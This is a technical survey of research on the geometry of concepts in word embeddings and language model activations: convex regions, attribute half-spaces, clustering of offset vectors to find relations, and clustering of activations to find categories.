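A subspace describes the directions in which the members of a category vary, but it has no edges. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors describes human concepts as regions instead. In his theory of conceptual spaces, the dimensions are qualities that people can interpret, such as hue or pitch, and they form domains such as colour, shape and taste. A natural property is a convex region of one domain, which means that if x and y belong to it, so does every point between them:

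(1 − t)x + ty, for t from 0 to 1

Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021) explain how these properties combine in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*. "Apple" might consist of the regions for red, round and sweet, along with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the domains are correlated. "Sky blue" is a region inside "blue", so the theory can represent hierarchies without an extra rule.

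One reason to expect convexity is that people seem to organise categories around typical examples, or prototypes. A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q if

2(q − p)·x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The points nearest to p are those in all such half-spaces, and an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* adds that distance from the prototype can represent how typical a member is. For example, robins are more typical birds than penguins or emus.

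*A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (Hernández-Conde) argues against the convexity requirement, partly on the grounds that the outline of an apple is not convex. Gärdenfors replied that the claim concerns the set of apple shapes within a space of shapes, not the outline of any one apple. He conceded that nobody can test this directly until he specifies the structure of that space. *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces* (Gärdenfors and Williams, 2001) describes weaker conditions. For example, a region is star-shaped if it has at least one central point that can be joined to every other point in the region by a straight line that stays inside it.

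Convexity is easier to test in neural networks because their activations already lie in a known space. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues measured it in two ways in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). For Euclidean convexity, they took two activations from the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, ran these points through the rest of the network and counted how many stayed in the class. For graph convexity, they linked every activation to its ten nearest neighbours and counted how much of the shortest path between two members of a class stayed inside it. The second measure can follow a curved group because each link is short enough to treat as straight.

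Graph convexity and Euclidean convexity were both well above the scores for random labels in models of images, sound, movement, text and blood cells. For graph convexity, random labels score about 1 divided by the number of classes. The text model was RoBERTa, with 20 newsgroup topics as classes. The two scores correlated at 0.57, so they measure related but different properties. In the last layer, Euclidean convexity is perfect by construction because the network separates classes with flat boundaries, so the score there is no evidence of a natural category, and scores from earlier layers are more informative.

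### Categories as combinations of attributes

Xiong builds categories out of half-spaces, one for each attribute. An animal with vector v counts as flying if v·d ≥ τ, where d is the direction for "can fly" and τ is a threshold. A category is the set of vectors that meet the thresholds for all its attributes. For example, "flies and hunts" is the region where two half-spaces overlap, and it contains the eagle.

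The idea comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that defines a concept as a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object has all of those attributes. These concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a largest concept below both and a smallest concept above both. A concept can have several parents, so "eagle" can be below both "flies" and "hunts".

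Xiong tested this on five parts of WordNet. GPT-4o listed suitable attributes and decided which concepts had which. For each attribute, Xiong fitted the direction that best separated the positive examples from the negative ones and put the threshold halfway between their averages. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of true attributes found (100 is perfect):

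| Domain | Concepts | Random directions | Class averages | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 |
| Food | 2,506 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 |
| Events | 1,009 | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Xiong also used the attributes to predict which concepts fall under which others in WordNet. For animals, the attributes scored 77.1, compared with 66.7 for class averages and 47.3 for the random baseline.

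The attribute scores show that many attributes are roughly linear, but these scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgements. The method also needs those judgements as labels to find the directions, so it cannot discover categories without supervision. The evidence for the lattice operations is mixed too. The smallest category above "dog" and "wolf" contained sensible terms such as "predator" and "canine". The overlap of "horse" and "zebra" should have been empty, since no horse is a zebra, but it contained "pony", "stallion" and other words for horses.

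### Groups that fit one definition but not another

The three accounts agree in many simple cases, but not in all. Suppose the twelve months lie on a circle and the vector for "year" is at its centre. And suppose that Bushnaq's thousand animals spread out in all fifty dimensions, and that "large" is the only attribute for size. Then the definitions give these answers:

| Group | Low-dimensional? | Convex region without outsiders? | Combination of listed attributes? |
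|---|---|---|---|
| The twelve months | Yes, a plane | No | No |
| Large animals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medium-sized animals | No | Yes | No |

The months fail the second test because the point halfway between January and July is "year", so every convex region that contains the months also contains "year". They could still pass Tětková and colleagues' graph test, since a path from month to month can go around the circle. Large animals are all on one side of a flat boundary but differ from one another in every other way, so no low-dimensional subspace contains them. Medium-sized animals lie in a convex region between two parallel boundaries, but a single threshold for "large" gives only one of those boundaries.

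A strict list of attributes can also exclude genuine members. If "bird" requires "can fly", penguins and emus don't count, whereas a region around a prototype can include them as atypical birds. Xiong's version with graded membership reduces this problem.

Regions and half-spaces also become too permissive as the number of dimensions grows. In a space with d dimensions, a flat boundary can divide d + 1 points in any way, unless the points all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096-dimensional activations, so almost any selection from 4,000 concepts, even a random one, would fit in a half-space that excludes the rest. Even "year" would be separable from the months if it lay slightly outside their plane. A boundary is therefore evidence of a category only if it also correctly classifies concepts that weren't used to fit it.

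## Can shared relations be found by clustering difference vectors?

If every capital differs from its country by nearly the same offset, a program should be able to find this relation without knowing that Oslo goes with Norway. It can compute the offsets between all the concept vectors and look for places where many of them coincide:

1. Compute the offset b − a for every pair of concepts.
2. Optionally, divide each offset by its length, so that only its direction matters.
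3. Cluster the offsets, for example with k-means.
4. Read each cluster as a candidate relation and list its pairs.

In the toy space with France at (1, 0, 0), Paris at (1, 0, 1), Japan at (0, 1, 0) and Tokyo at (0, 1, 1), the six pairs have four different offsets:

| Pairs | Offset |
|---|---|
| France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo | (0, 0, 1) |
| France → Japan, Paris → Tokyo | (−1, 1, 0) |
| France → Tokyo | (−1, 1, 1) |
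| Paris → Japan | (−1, 1, −1) |

The method finds two relations here, "country to capital" and "French to Japanese", because a parallelogram has two pairs of parallel sides.

Whether to normalise the offsets in step 2 depends on how strict the search should be. Two pairs with equal offsets form a parallelogram, while two pairs whose offsets have the same direction but different lengths form a trapezoid (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Concepts*). In the variant of the toy example with Tokyo at (0, 1, 2), the two country–capital offsets are equal only after normalising.

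The order of subtraction also matters, since Paris − France and Japan − Tokyo point in opposite directions. A program can include both orders, but then every relation appears twice, once in each direction. Symmetric relations cannot have a shared offset. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) note in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* that "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible". That could hold only if the two words had the same vector.

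### Fifty million pairs

Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs, and storing their offsets takes about 400 gigabytes at 2,000 dimensions and four bytes per number. k-means is still practical at this size, because it compares each offset only with the cluster centres and can recompute the offsets as needed. With 1,000 centres, one round takes about 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Algorithms that first compare every offset with every other, such as standard spectral clustering, would need a table with more than 10¹⁵ entries.

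A harder problem is that related pairs are rare. Of the 50 million offsets, a relation with 100 pairs supplies only one in 500,000. If k-means sorts the offsets into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 50,000 members. Even if all 100 pairs landed in one cluster of that size, they would make up only 0.2% of it, and a person reading a sample of the cluster would probably not notice them.

### Clusters around a shared word

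Offsets form clusters even when the vectors have no structure at all. Take three independent random vectors a, b and c, all of length r, in a space with many dimensions. Such vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so

(a − b)·(a − c) = ‖a‖² − a·c − a·b + b·c ≈ r²

The two offsets each have length about √2·r, so their cosine similarity is about r² / 2r² = ½. Two offsets with no vector in common have a cosine similarity near 0.

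With 10,000 concepts, each one is therefore at the centre of a star of 9,999 offsets that have cosines of about ½ with one another. Their average is close to the concept's own vector a, because the other vectors cancel out, and each offset has a cosine of about 0.71 with that average. K-means tends to group a star like this into a cluster, even though its offsets share only a concept, such as France, and not a relation.

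Real relations may well be looser than these stars. Suppose each pair's offset is a common vector v plus independent noise of length s. The cosine between two such offsets is about

‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + s²)

which exceeds ½ only if the common part is longer than the noise. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured these cosines in word2vec embeddings for the 40 relations of BATS, with up to 50 word pairs each, and found them small but generally positive.

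One safeguard is to accept a cluster only if its pairs contain many different words on both sides. This removes the stars from the results, but k-means will still have placed most of its centres on them. This filter also rules out relations in which many words share a partner, such as the relation between the names of animals and the word "animal".

Words don't have to be identical to cause this problem. If the starting words of two pairs have a cosine of ρ, their end words have a cosine of σ, and the words are otherwise unrelated, then the offsets have a cosine of

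(ρ + σ) / 2

A shared starting word corresponds to ρ = 1 and σ = 0. If all countries have cosines of 0.6 with one another and so do all capitals, then any two country-to-capital offsets have a cosine of about 0.6, however the countries and capitals are paired.

### The right direction with the wrong pairs

Fournier and colleagues call this effect offset concentration. The offsets in their examples, France–London and China–Ottawa, can be similar simply because countries lie in one part of the space and capitals in another. The embeddings would then separate countries from capitals without relating each country to its own capital.

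Tests on hand-picked pairs leave out wrong pairs such as France–London, but a search over all pairs includes them. A hundred countries and their capitals give 10,000 country-to-capital offsets, of which only 100 are correct. The average of all 10,000 is the average capital minus the average country, which is also the average of the 100 correct offsets. A cluster can therefore have the right centre while 99% of its pairs are wrong. In the toy space, the correct pairs lie at the centre and France → Tokyo has a cosine of only 0.58 with it, so sorting pairs by their distance from the centre would separate the correct ones from the wrong ones, though noisy offsets make this harder.

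Fournier and colleagues tested whether the pairing of words matters by keeping the starting words of a relation and shuffling the end words, 50 times per relation. They compared the cosines between the true offsets with those between the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine from the true set is higher than one from a shuffled set, so 0.5 means that the pairing makes no difference and 1 means that every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one. Several standard word embeddings showed pairing consistency on BATS, although concentration may account for part of the success of word analogies. A search could apply the same test to its clusters after assigning each word one partner.

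Their analysis also explains how a relation can do well on analogy questions even if its offsets would not cluster. Let o₁ be Paris − France and o₂ be Beijing − China. The test adds o₁ to China and measures how close the result is to Beijing. Apart from the vectors' lengths, the score is

(China + o₁)·Beijing = China·Beijing + o₁·o₂ + o₁·China

Only the middle term compares the two offsets. In word2vec, the first term was usually the largest, and it is high whenever a country's vector is similar to its capital's. Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers also helps, because the nearest word is otherwise often "China" itself. Neither effect helps offset clustering, which depends entirely on how similar the offsets are.

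### Taking candidate pairs from spelling or text

A search needs far fewer offsets if it uses something other than the vectors to choose which words to pair. *Unsupervised Morphology Induction Using Word Embeddings* (Soricut and Och, 2015) uses spelling to discover word-formation rules. Its English vocabulary has 1.2 million words, or about 7 × 10¹¹ pairs. The method keeps only pairs that differ by a change of prefix or suffix, such as "bored" and "boring", and treats each kind of change as a candidate rule.

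Many of these rules were coincidences, such as dropping an initial "S" to turn "Scream" into "cream". To filter them out, they tested up to 1,000 pairs per rule against one another. For example, they might add the offset from "dog" to "dogs" to the vector for "car" and check whether "cars" was among the 100 nearest words. Replacing "-ed" with "-ing" passed this check 68% of the time and replacing "-y" with "-ies" passed 70% of the time, but dropping the initial "S" passed only 1.6% of the time.

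They then grouped the offsets within each rule. The program picked the offset that worked for the most pairs, set those pairs aside, and repeated this on the rest until the best offset worked for fewer than ten pairs. Unlike k-means, this procedure doesn't need the number of groups in advance. It also separated two meanings of the suffix "-s", the plural in "inventions" and the verb ending in "enlists".

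With the resulting rules, Soricut and Och could estimate vectors for rare words from more common related words. On a set of rare English words, this raised the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings from 0.36 to 0.42. They also held back information about less common words in seven languages and tried to recover the words' analyses, succeeding for 81–92% of the words that had one. But the reference analyses came from the same method with a larger vocabulary, so this test mostly measures consistency. The method cannot find relations like the one between France and Paris, because no spelling rule turns one word into the other.

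Text can also supply candidate pairs. *RelBERT* (2023) surveys several systems that find them without labels, including DIRT, which compares the grammatical paths that link two nouns in a sentence, and pair2vec, which trains a network to summarise the contexts in which two words appear together. These systems can group pairs by relation without subtracting any vectors, so they reveal little about how a language model arranges its concepts.

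### Clustering pairs that are already known to be related

Most studies of offset clustering begin with pairs from a dictionary or an analogy test. The clustering algorithm gets no labels, but people have already removed the unrelated pairs.

The method can work very well on such data. Gohourou and Kuwabara (2023) clustered GloVe difference vectors for the word pairs in Mikolov and colleagues' 14 relations in *An Investigation on Word Embedding Offset Clustering as Relationship Classification*. They compared the clusters with the true relations using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. K-means scored 0.79, and a Gaussian mixture, a relative of k-means that allows elongated clusters, scored 0.85. When they added the two word vectors instead of subtracting them, k-means scored only 0.36. The results also depended on the algorithm, as a hierarchical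 method that repeatedly merges the two clusters with the closest members scored below 0.01 on the same difference vectors.

*Derivational Morphological Relations in Word Embeddings* (Musil, Vidra and Mareček, 2019) used k-means to cluster the difference vectors of Czech word pairs like "bake" and "baker". The pairs came from a lexical database, and two native speakers had sorted them into 21 classes. The main score was the V-measure, which is 1 if each cluster contains only one relation and each relation falls into only one cluster. Scaling all the word vectors to the same length before subtracting raised the score from 0.39 to 0.62. In another experiment with different training text, k-means scored 0.63 and random clusters scored 0.04.

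Grouping the same pairs by their parts of speech alone scored even higher, at 0.69. A cluster of verb-to-noun offsets might therefore show only that verbs and nouns lie in different regions. But k-means found more than differences in part of speech. Labelling each k-means cluster with its most common class gave the right class for 84% of pairs, compared with 46% when pairs were grouped by parts of speech. K-means also separated out two kinds of verb-to-verb derivation, with precisions of 97% and 93%, when all classes were equally large.

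*Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues, 2015) tested a wider range of relations, using 12,458 word pairs from 15 relation types. Spectral clustering, which groups items by their pairwise similarities, reached a V-measure of only about 0.36 with word2vec. Grammatical relations formed compact clusters, and one cluster held about 90% of the pairs like "accept" and "accepts". Pairs related by meaning were spread across many clusters, often by topic. For example, pairs of a whole and its part were split into clusters for weapons, dwellings, vehicles and so on.

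The collective nouns (such as "army" for ants) fell into a large mixed cluster of pairs whose second word was an animal, such as "ambush" and "tigers", or "antibiotics" and "bacteria". These offsets had similar end words but no common relation, an effect the formula (ρ + σ) / 2 predicts. Words with several senses caused other errors. For example, the pair "utensil" and "saw" was grouped with the past tenses because "saw" is also the past tense of "see".

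### What happened when unrelated pairs were added

Vylomova and colleagues did not add unrelated pairs to their clustering experiment, but they did add them to a second experiment with supervised classifiers. When every test pair belonged to one of nine known relations, a linear classifier trained on labelled offsets had an average F1 score of 0.97. They then trained a separate classifier for each relation and mixed the test pairs with an equal number of random ones. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that really had the relation, fell sharply for several relations. The table also shows how widely each relation had scattered in the clustering experiment, where 0 means that all its pairs were in one cluster:

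| Relation | Example | Scatter | Precision with random pairs | Precision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, first → third person | accept → accepts | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Noun, singular → plural | year → years | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Verb, present → past | know → knew | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Collective noun → member | army → ants | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Whole → part | airplane → cockpit | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
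| Category → member | animal → dog | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Action → object | zip → coat | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

The classifiers typically made mistakes such as treating "turn" and "took" as the present and past tense of one verb, or "have" and "works" as two forms of one verb. They had learned which classes of words a relation connects but not which words go together.

Vylomova and colleagues got better results when they retrained with wrong examples. They made these by reversing some pairs and shuffling the partners in others, much as Fournier and colleagues later did in their test. Precision for parts and wholes rose from 0.13 to 0.95, while the share of true pairs found fell from 0.96 to 0.84. For collective nouns, that share fell from 0.74 to 0.41. A search without labels can't use this method directly, because making wrong pairs requires knowing a relation's correct ones.

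A test that uses only as many random pairs as true ones is also very easy. Among 50 million pairs, a detector that wrongly accepts one unrelated pair in a thousand will return about 50,000 false pairs along with the 100 true ones.

### Relations that need several offsets

Some relations are too varied for a single offset to capture. In *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014) studied how Chinese words relate to broader categories, such as "goldfish" to "fish". The offset from "shrimp" to "prawn" resembled the one from "fish" to "goldfish", but the offset from "labourer" to "carpenter" did not. When they plotted the offsets, animal pairs and occupation pairs formed separate clusters.

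They therefore used clustering as a first step towards more flexible maps. They took 15,247 word–category pairs from a thesaurus, grouped their offsets with k-means, and fitted one matrix Φₖ to each cluster by minimising the average of

‖Φₖx − y‖²

where x is the vector for a word and y the vector for its category. To test a new pair, the program finds the cluster whose centre is nearest to the offset y − x and checks whether Φₖx comes close enough to y. Because one matrix cannot send "dragonfly" to both "insect" and "animal", they clustered direct and indirect categories separately, and the best results on their development data came from 20 clusters for the direct ones and 5 for the indirect ones.

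Several maps worked better than one. On hand-labelled hierarchies for 418 Chinese terms, the method had an F1 score of 73.7%, compared with 62.1% for the team's earlier web-mining method and 73.2% for one that combined the thesaurus with Wikipedia. Using all three resources together gave 80.3%. When a word and its category had nearly the same vector, with a cosine above 0.8, the method found only 9.5% of the true pairs, probably because such a short offset contains little information about the relation.

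Offsets can also vary continuously instead of falling into separate clusters. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (Lee, 2015) found that word pairs in the same relation lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and used known pairs to compute that subspace and find new pairs. k-means would tend to split such a relation into several clusters. As with the Chinese categories, someone had to choose the relation first.

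### Searching all pairs in Gemma 2 2B

Li and colleagues ran the full search in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They used the directions of SAE features as the concept vectors, computed the difference between every pair, and clustered these differences with k-means. Their first search produced mostly noise.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's early layers, where many SAE features correspond to a single token and lie close to that token's activation. They took activations for word pairs from an existing dataset of labelled relations. Even these pairs were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids. At layer 0, the offsets varied most along a direction that mainly reflected the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. Li and colleagues call such directions, which are unrelated to meaning, distractors. They could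 not always tell what a distractor represented.

The toy example shows how much damage word length can do. Add a "Swiss" coordinate and a coordinate for the number of letters. Switzerland has 11 letters and Bern has 4, so the offset between them has −7 in the last place. The last two columns give each offset's cosine with the one from Switzerland to Bern:

| Pair | Offset (French, Japanese, Swiss, capital, letters) | Without letters | With letters |
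|---|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.80 |
| Japan → Tokyo | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland → Paris | (1, 0, −1, 1, −6) | 0.58 | 0.97 |

Without the letter coordinate, the three correct pairs have the same difference vector. With it, Switzerland → Bern is closer to the wrong pair Switzerland → Paris than to either of the other correct pairs, because both go from a long word to a short one. A clustering program would probably group these two pairs and leave out Japan → Tokyo.

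Li and colleagues removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). This method looks for directions w that make the ratio

wᵀBw / wᵀSw

as large as possible. B measures how much the average offsets of different relations vary, and S measures how much offsets vary within a relation. In the toy example, the letter coordinate ranges from −7 to 0 within the capital relation, while the capital coordinate is always 1. LDA therefore gives little weight to letters and a lot to "capital", provided that the other relations in the data don't share that coordinate. After projecting Gemma's offsets onto the directions that LDA chose, Li and colleagues saw much tighter clusters and better parallelograms. The relations were easier to separate in layer 12 than at the start of the model.

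Computing S, however, requires labels showing that Switzerland → Bern and Japan → Tokyo belong to the same relation. These labels came from the dataset, so the repaired search is no longer unsupervised. Using the clusters from the first search as labels instead would be circular, since LDA would tighten those clusters whether or not they were meaningful. Tighter clusters among the pairs used to fit LDA are also weak evidence of shared relations, because LDA can usually separate even randomly labeled pairs when there are more dimensions than pairs. A better test would be to fit LDA on some relations and then look for others in the same projection.

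Another option is to use PCA to remove the directions of greatest variation, which requires no labels. In the toy example, this would mostly remove the letter coordinate. But PCA cannot distinguish word length from a strong difference in meaning, and someone still has to decide how many directions to remove.

### Filtering out word length without relation labels

Feucht and colleagues found a more principled filter inside the language model itself. Attention heads are the components that move information from one token to another. Earlier work had identified "concept induction heads", which copy the meaning of a word, and "token induction heads", which copy its exact tokens. Each head h reads an activation through a matrix Vₕ and writes its output through another matrix, Oₕ. Feucht and colleagues added up the products of these matrices for the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama 2 7B,

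L = Σ OₕVₕ

and multiplied each word's activation by L before doing any arithmetic. This keeps the information that the heads normally copy, and it doesn't require a list of countries and capitals.

For analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time with this filter and 47% with the raw activations. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did after seeing five examples. The filter still worked with only the strongest 256 of its 4,096 dimensions. Summing over all the model's attention heads, instead of only the selected ones, was less effective on most tasks.

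The corresponding filter from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Word length and spelling are therefore distractors only for some relations. A search might need to run once with each filter, since plural nouns showed up with both filters but plural verbs showed up only with the token filter.

Feucht and colleagues tested known relations rather than searching for new ones. They looked for each answer only among the words in that task's list, and they placed a suitable phrase before every word, such as "You will have to pay in" for currencies. The currency results were much worse without the phrase, possibly because a word like "real" is hard to recognise as money on its own. A program could apply the same filter to all its concept vectors before clustering the offsets, but the right phrase would be unknown, and the filter would not remove the clusters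 around shared words.

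## Does clustering nearby vectors recover meaningful categories?

One can look for categories, such as animals or place names, by clustering the vectors themselves rather than the offsets between them, which are used to look for relations. This assumes that similar words have nearby vectors. In several language models, people or judging models found that most of the clusters they examined made sense. Researchers have hardly tested whether those clusters also have linear structure.

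### Three ways to group by closeness

Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging clusters, two at a time, until the desired number remains. Ward's criterion decides which two to merge. If clusters A and B have n_A and n_B members and averages m_A and m_B, merging them raises the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster averages by

n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B) · ‖m_A − m_B‖²

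At each step, the algorithm merges the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance between vectors and their cluster's average. Merging two single vectors a distance of 1 apart adds ½ to this total, while merging two clusters of 100 vectors whose averages are 1 apart adds 50. Ward's criterion therefore tends to produce compact clusters of similar size. Hierarchical clustering can also stop at a distance threshold instead of a fixed number of clusters, as in *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), which groups uses of words by meaning.

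Recursive k-means works from the top down, using ordinary k-means to make a few broad clusters, then splitting each of them in two, and so on. K-means tends to produce round clusters of similar size, which suits language poorly because a few words are very common and most are rare. In a search for recurring words in unlabelled speech, *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) found that bottom-up methods recovered more distinct words than k-means in all three languages tested. That advantage may not extend to bottom-up clustering with Ward's criterion, which, like k-means, measures distances from cluster averages.

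HDBSCAN looks for dense regions. It gives each vector a a core distance c(a), the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, and replaces the distance between a and b with

max(c(a), c(b), ‖a − b‖)

This pushes isolated vectors away from all the others. The algorithm then links vectors in order of distance, starting with the closest pair, keeps the dense groups that reach a minimum size, and labels the remaining vectors as noise. Because density is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, researchers often run UMAP first. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours and finds an arrangement in fewer dimensions that keeps neighbours together. This may bend straight lines and change large distances.

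| Method | Shape it favours | Number of groups | Vectors that fit nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, with Ward's criterion | Compact, similar sizes | Set by the user, directly or through a threshold | Forced into a cluster |
| Recursive k-means | Compact, similar sizes | Set by the user | Forced into a cluster |
| UMAP, then HDBSCAN | Any dense shape | Depends on the density and the minimum size | Labelled as noise |

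Hierarchical clustering also takes a lot of time and memory, because it compares every vector with every other. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 activations and 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000, and that larger runs failed. K-means handled 500,000 in about seven minutes. To compare cluster quality, the researchers took the activation from which a model classifies a text, removed the direction of its cluster's average, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The two methods had similar effects in RoBERTa and Qwen2.5-3B. In Llama 2 7B, the effect with k-means was only about 40–60% of the effect with hierarchical clustering, although both were small.

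### Clusters in BERT and human categories

An influential early search used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) took 250,000 sentences from news articles and kept only words that occurred two to ten times, excluding function words. This left about 210,000 tokens, which they grouped into 1,000 clusters per layer with Ward's criterion. They chose 1,000 by trial and error because two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

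Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer and judged 243 (87%) meaningful. Some were finer than standard linguistic categories. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and its closest neighbour in the tree contained decimals used for money. Other clusters separated land, sea and flying animals. One grouped mothers and grandmothers with housekeepers and maids, even where the sentence did not indicate the person's sex.

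Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens belonged to one category. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech and 23% a pattern of capitalisation, but only 3.9% matched a WordNet category. The method would therefore have looked like a failure if the clusters had been scored against WordNet alone. However, the annotators did not judge any random groups for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those they would have found meaningful.

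Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared clusters with categories from classic psychology experiments, such as furniture, birds and fruit. They ran k-means on vectors from more than 40 models for 1,049 items in 34 categories, and told the algorithm how many categories to find. They mainly measured agreement by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. It averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size, and even word2vec and GloVe came close to the newer models. But psychologists had chosen every item as a candidate member of a category, so this was much easier than searching a whole vocabulary.

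### Testing clusters against decoys

The LessWrong experiment with 64 clusters, which included a control, used nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its author subtracted their average, scaled them to equal length and ran k-means on a random million of them, then split each cluster in two over five rounds to get 2,048 clusters. Some splits made sense. A cluster of nouns divided into physical and abstract things, and the physical things divided into objects and spaces. But the verbs split badly, with "is", "was", "are" and "be" on both sides. The word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence.

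In each trial of the decoy test, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received two sets of 20 text snippets. One set contained the 20 snippets nearest the centre of a single cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. Gemini identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with 64 clusters and improved only slightly as the number rose to 2,048. For a 65,536-feature SAE trained on the same layer, accuracy was about 79%.

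The comparison with the SAE somewhat favors the clusters. With 64 clusters, each cluster's 20 snippets were the best 0.01% of about 161,000 candidates, while an SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets included many weak ones. The test therefore shows that the cores of the clusters are coherent, but not that their outer members are. It is also fairly easy to pass, since a cluster whose snippets all highlight the word "in" would pass without being a semantic category.

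The author also replaced activations with a cluster's average direction. After "import java", substituting the direction for a cluster of Java package names beginning with "org" made the model continue with such a name. The write-up gives only two such examples, so it is unclear how many clusters have a similar effect.

A larger test of detection gave similar results. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) went through activations one by one, adding each to the nearest cluster if it was close enough and otherwise starting a new one. This produced 5,796 clusters in Gemma 2 2B. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose the best cluster, then tested whether closeness to that cluster could identify new texts containing the concept. The average score was 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SAE features chosen in the same way scored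 0.911, and probes trained on the labels scored 0.946. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.931, so recognising particular words is enough for much of this test.

The clusters also depended on the order in which the activations arrived. When Rumbelow shuffled the order and matched the old clusters to the new ones, the averages of the largest and tightest clusters had cosine similarities of about 0.8 with their matches, compared with about 0.6 for the smallest and loosest.

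### Dense regions, with many tokens left out

HDBSCAN shows how many activations lie in dense regions. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), Specht, Krey and colleagues applied it to nine language models, using 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences. They reduced each layer's activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP and required at least 50 tokens per cluster.

The median share of tokens that fell into a cluster was 0.45, declining from about 0.65 in early layers to 0.4 in later ones. A density-based measure of how well the clusters are separated, which runs from −1 to 1, had a median of 0.27, compared with about 0.5 in vision models. Because a cluster must contain at least 50 tokens, a word that occurs less often than that in the sample cannot have its own, so the search will mostly miss individual countries or animals unless they fall into a broader cluster.

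For two of the models, Specht and colleagues had another language model classify the clusters from all layers. "Syntactic" included punctuation, word endings and position in the sentence as well as grammar:

| Model | Clusters | Syntactic | Semantic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9,398 | 45.1% | 45.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11,496 | 53.2% | 39.8% | 7.0% |

These shares are only as reliable as the machine-written labels. The syntactic share stayed fairly high through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then fell as mixed clusters became more common. HDBSCAN also leaves out the most tokens in the later layers, where meaning plays a part in more of the clusters.

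Specht and colleagues describe the clusters as curved manifolds but did not fit a shape to any of them. UMAP's coordinates would be unsuitable for this, because a straight line there would not be evidence of a straight line in the model's vector space. The typical difference between distances before and after UMAP was 3 to 12 times the average original distance, although some of this may be a change of scale.

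### Grouping tokens by their signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, record only whether each coordinate of a vector is positive or negative, and ignore distances. When they replaced every coordinate of the final activation with its sign (+1 or −1), the models kept 56–94% of their top-five accuracy at predicting the next token.

For each token in the vocabulary, the method collects the tokens whose coordinates most often match its own in sign. It then clusters these neighbours using only the coordinates on which they disagree. The neighbours of "France", for example, split into names for its capital, such as "Paris" and "Parigi", and other countries, such as "Spain" and "Italy". A cluster counts as a concept if its members share more signs than expected by chance for a group of that size. Because the method does this for every token, a word can belong to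 several groups, which k-means does not allow.

The method found between 37,327 and 682,323 concepts in each of four language models, typically with about 20 tokens per concept. The signs that defined a concept also separated its tokens from random tokens almost perfectly, scoring 0.986 to 1.000 on the scale that Rumbelow used. This is unsurprising because the method grouped tokens by their shared signs. Better evidence is that the signs could detect nearly all of 175 hand-picked categories in trained models, but at most 11 in models with random weights.

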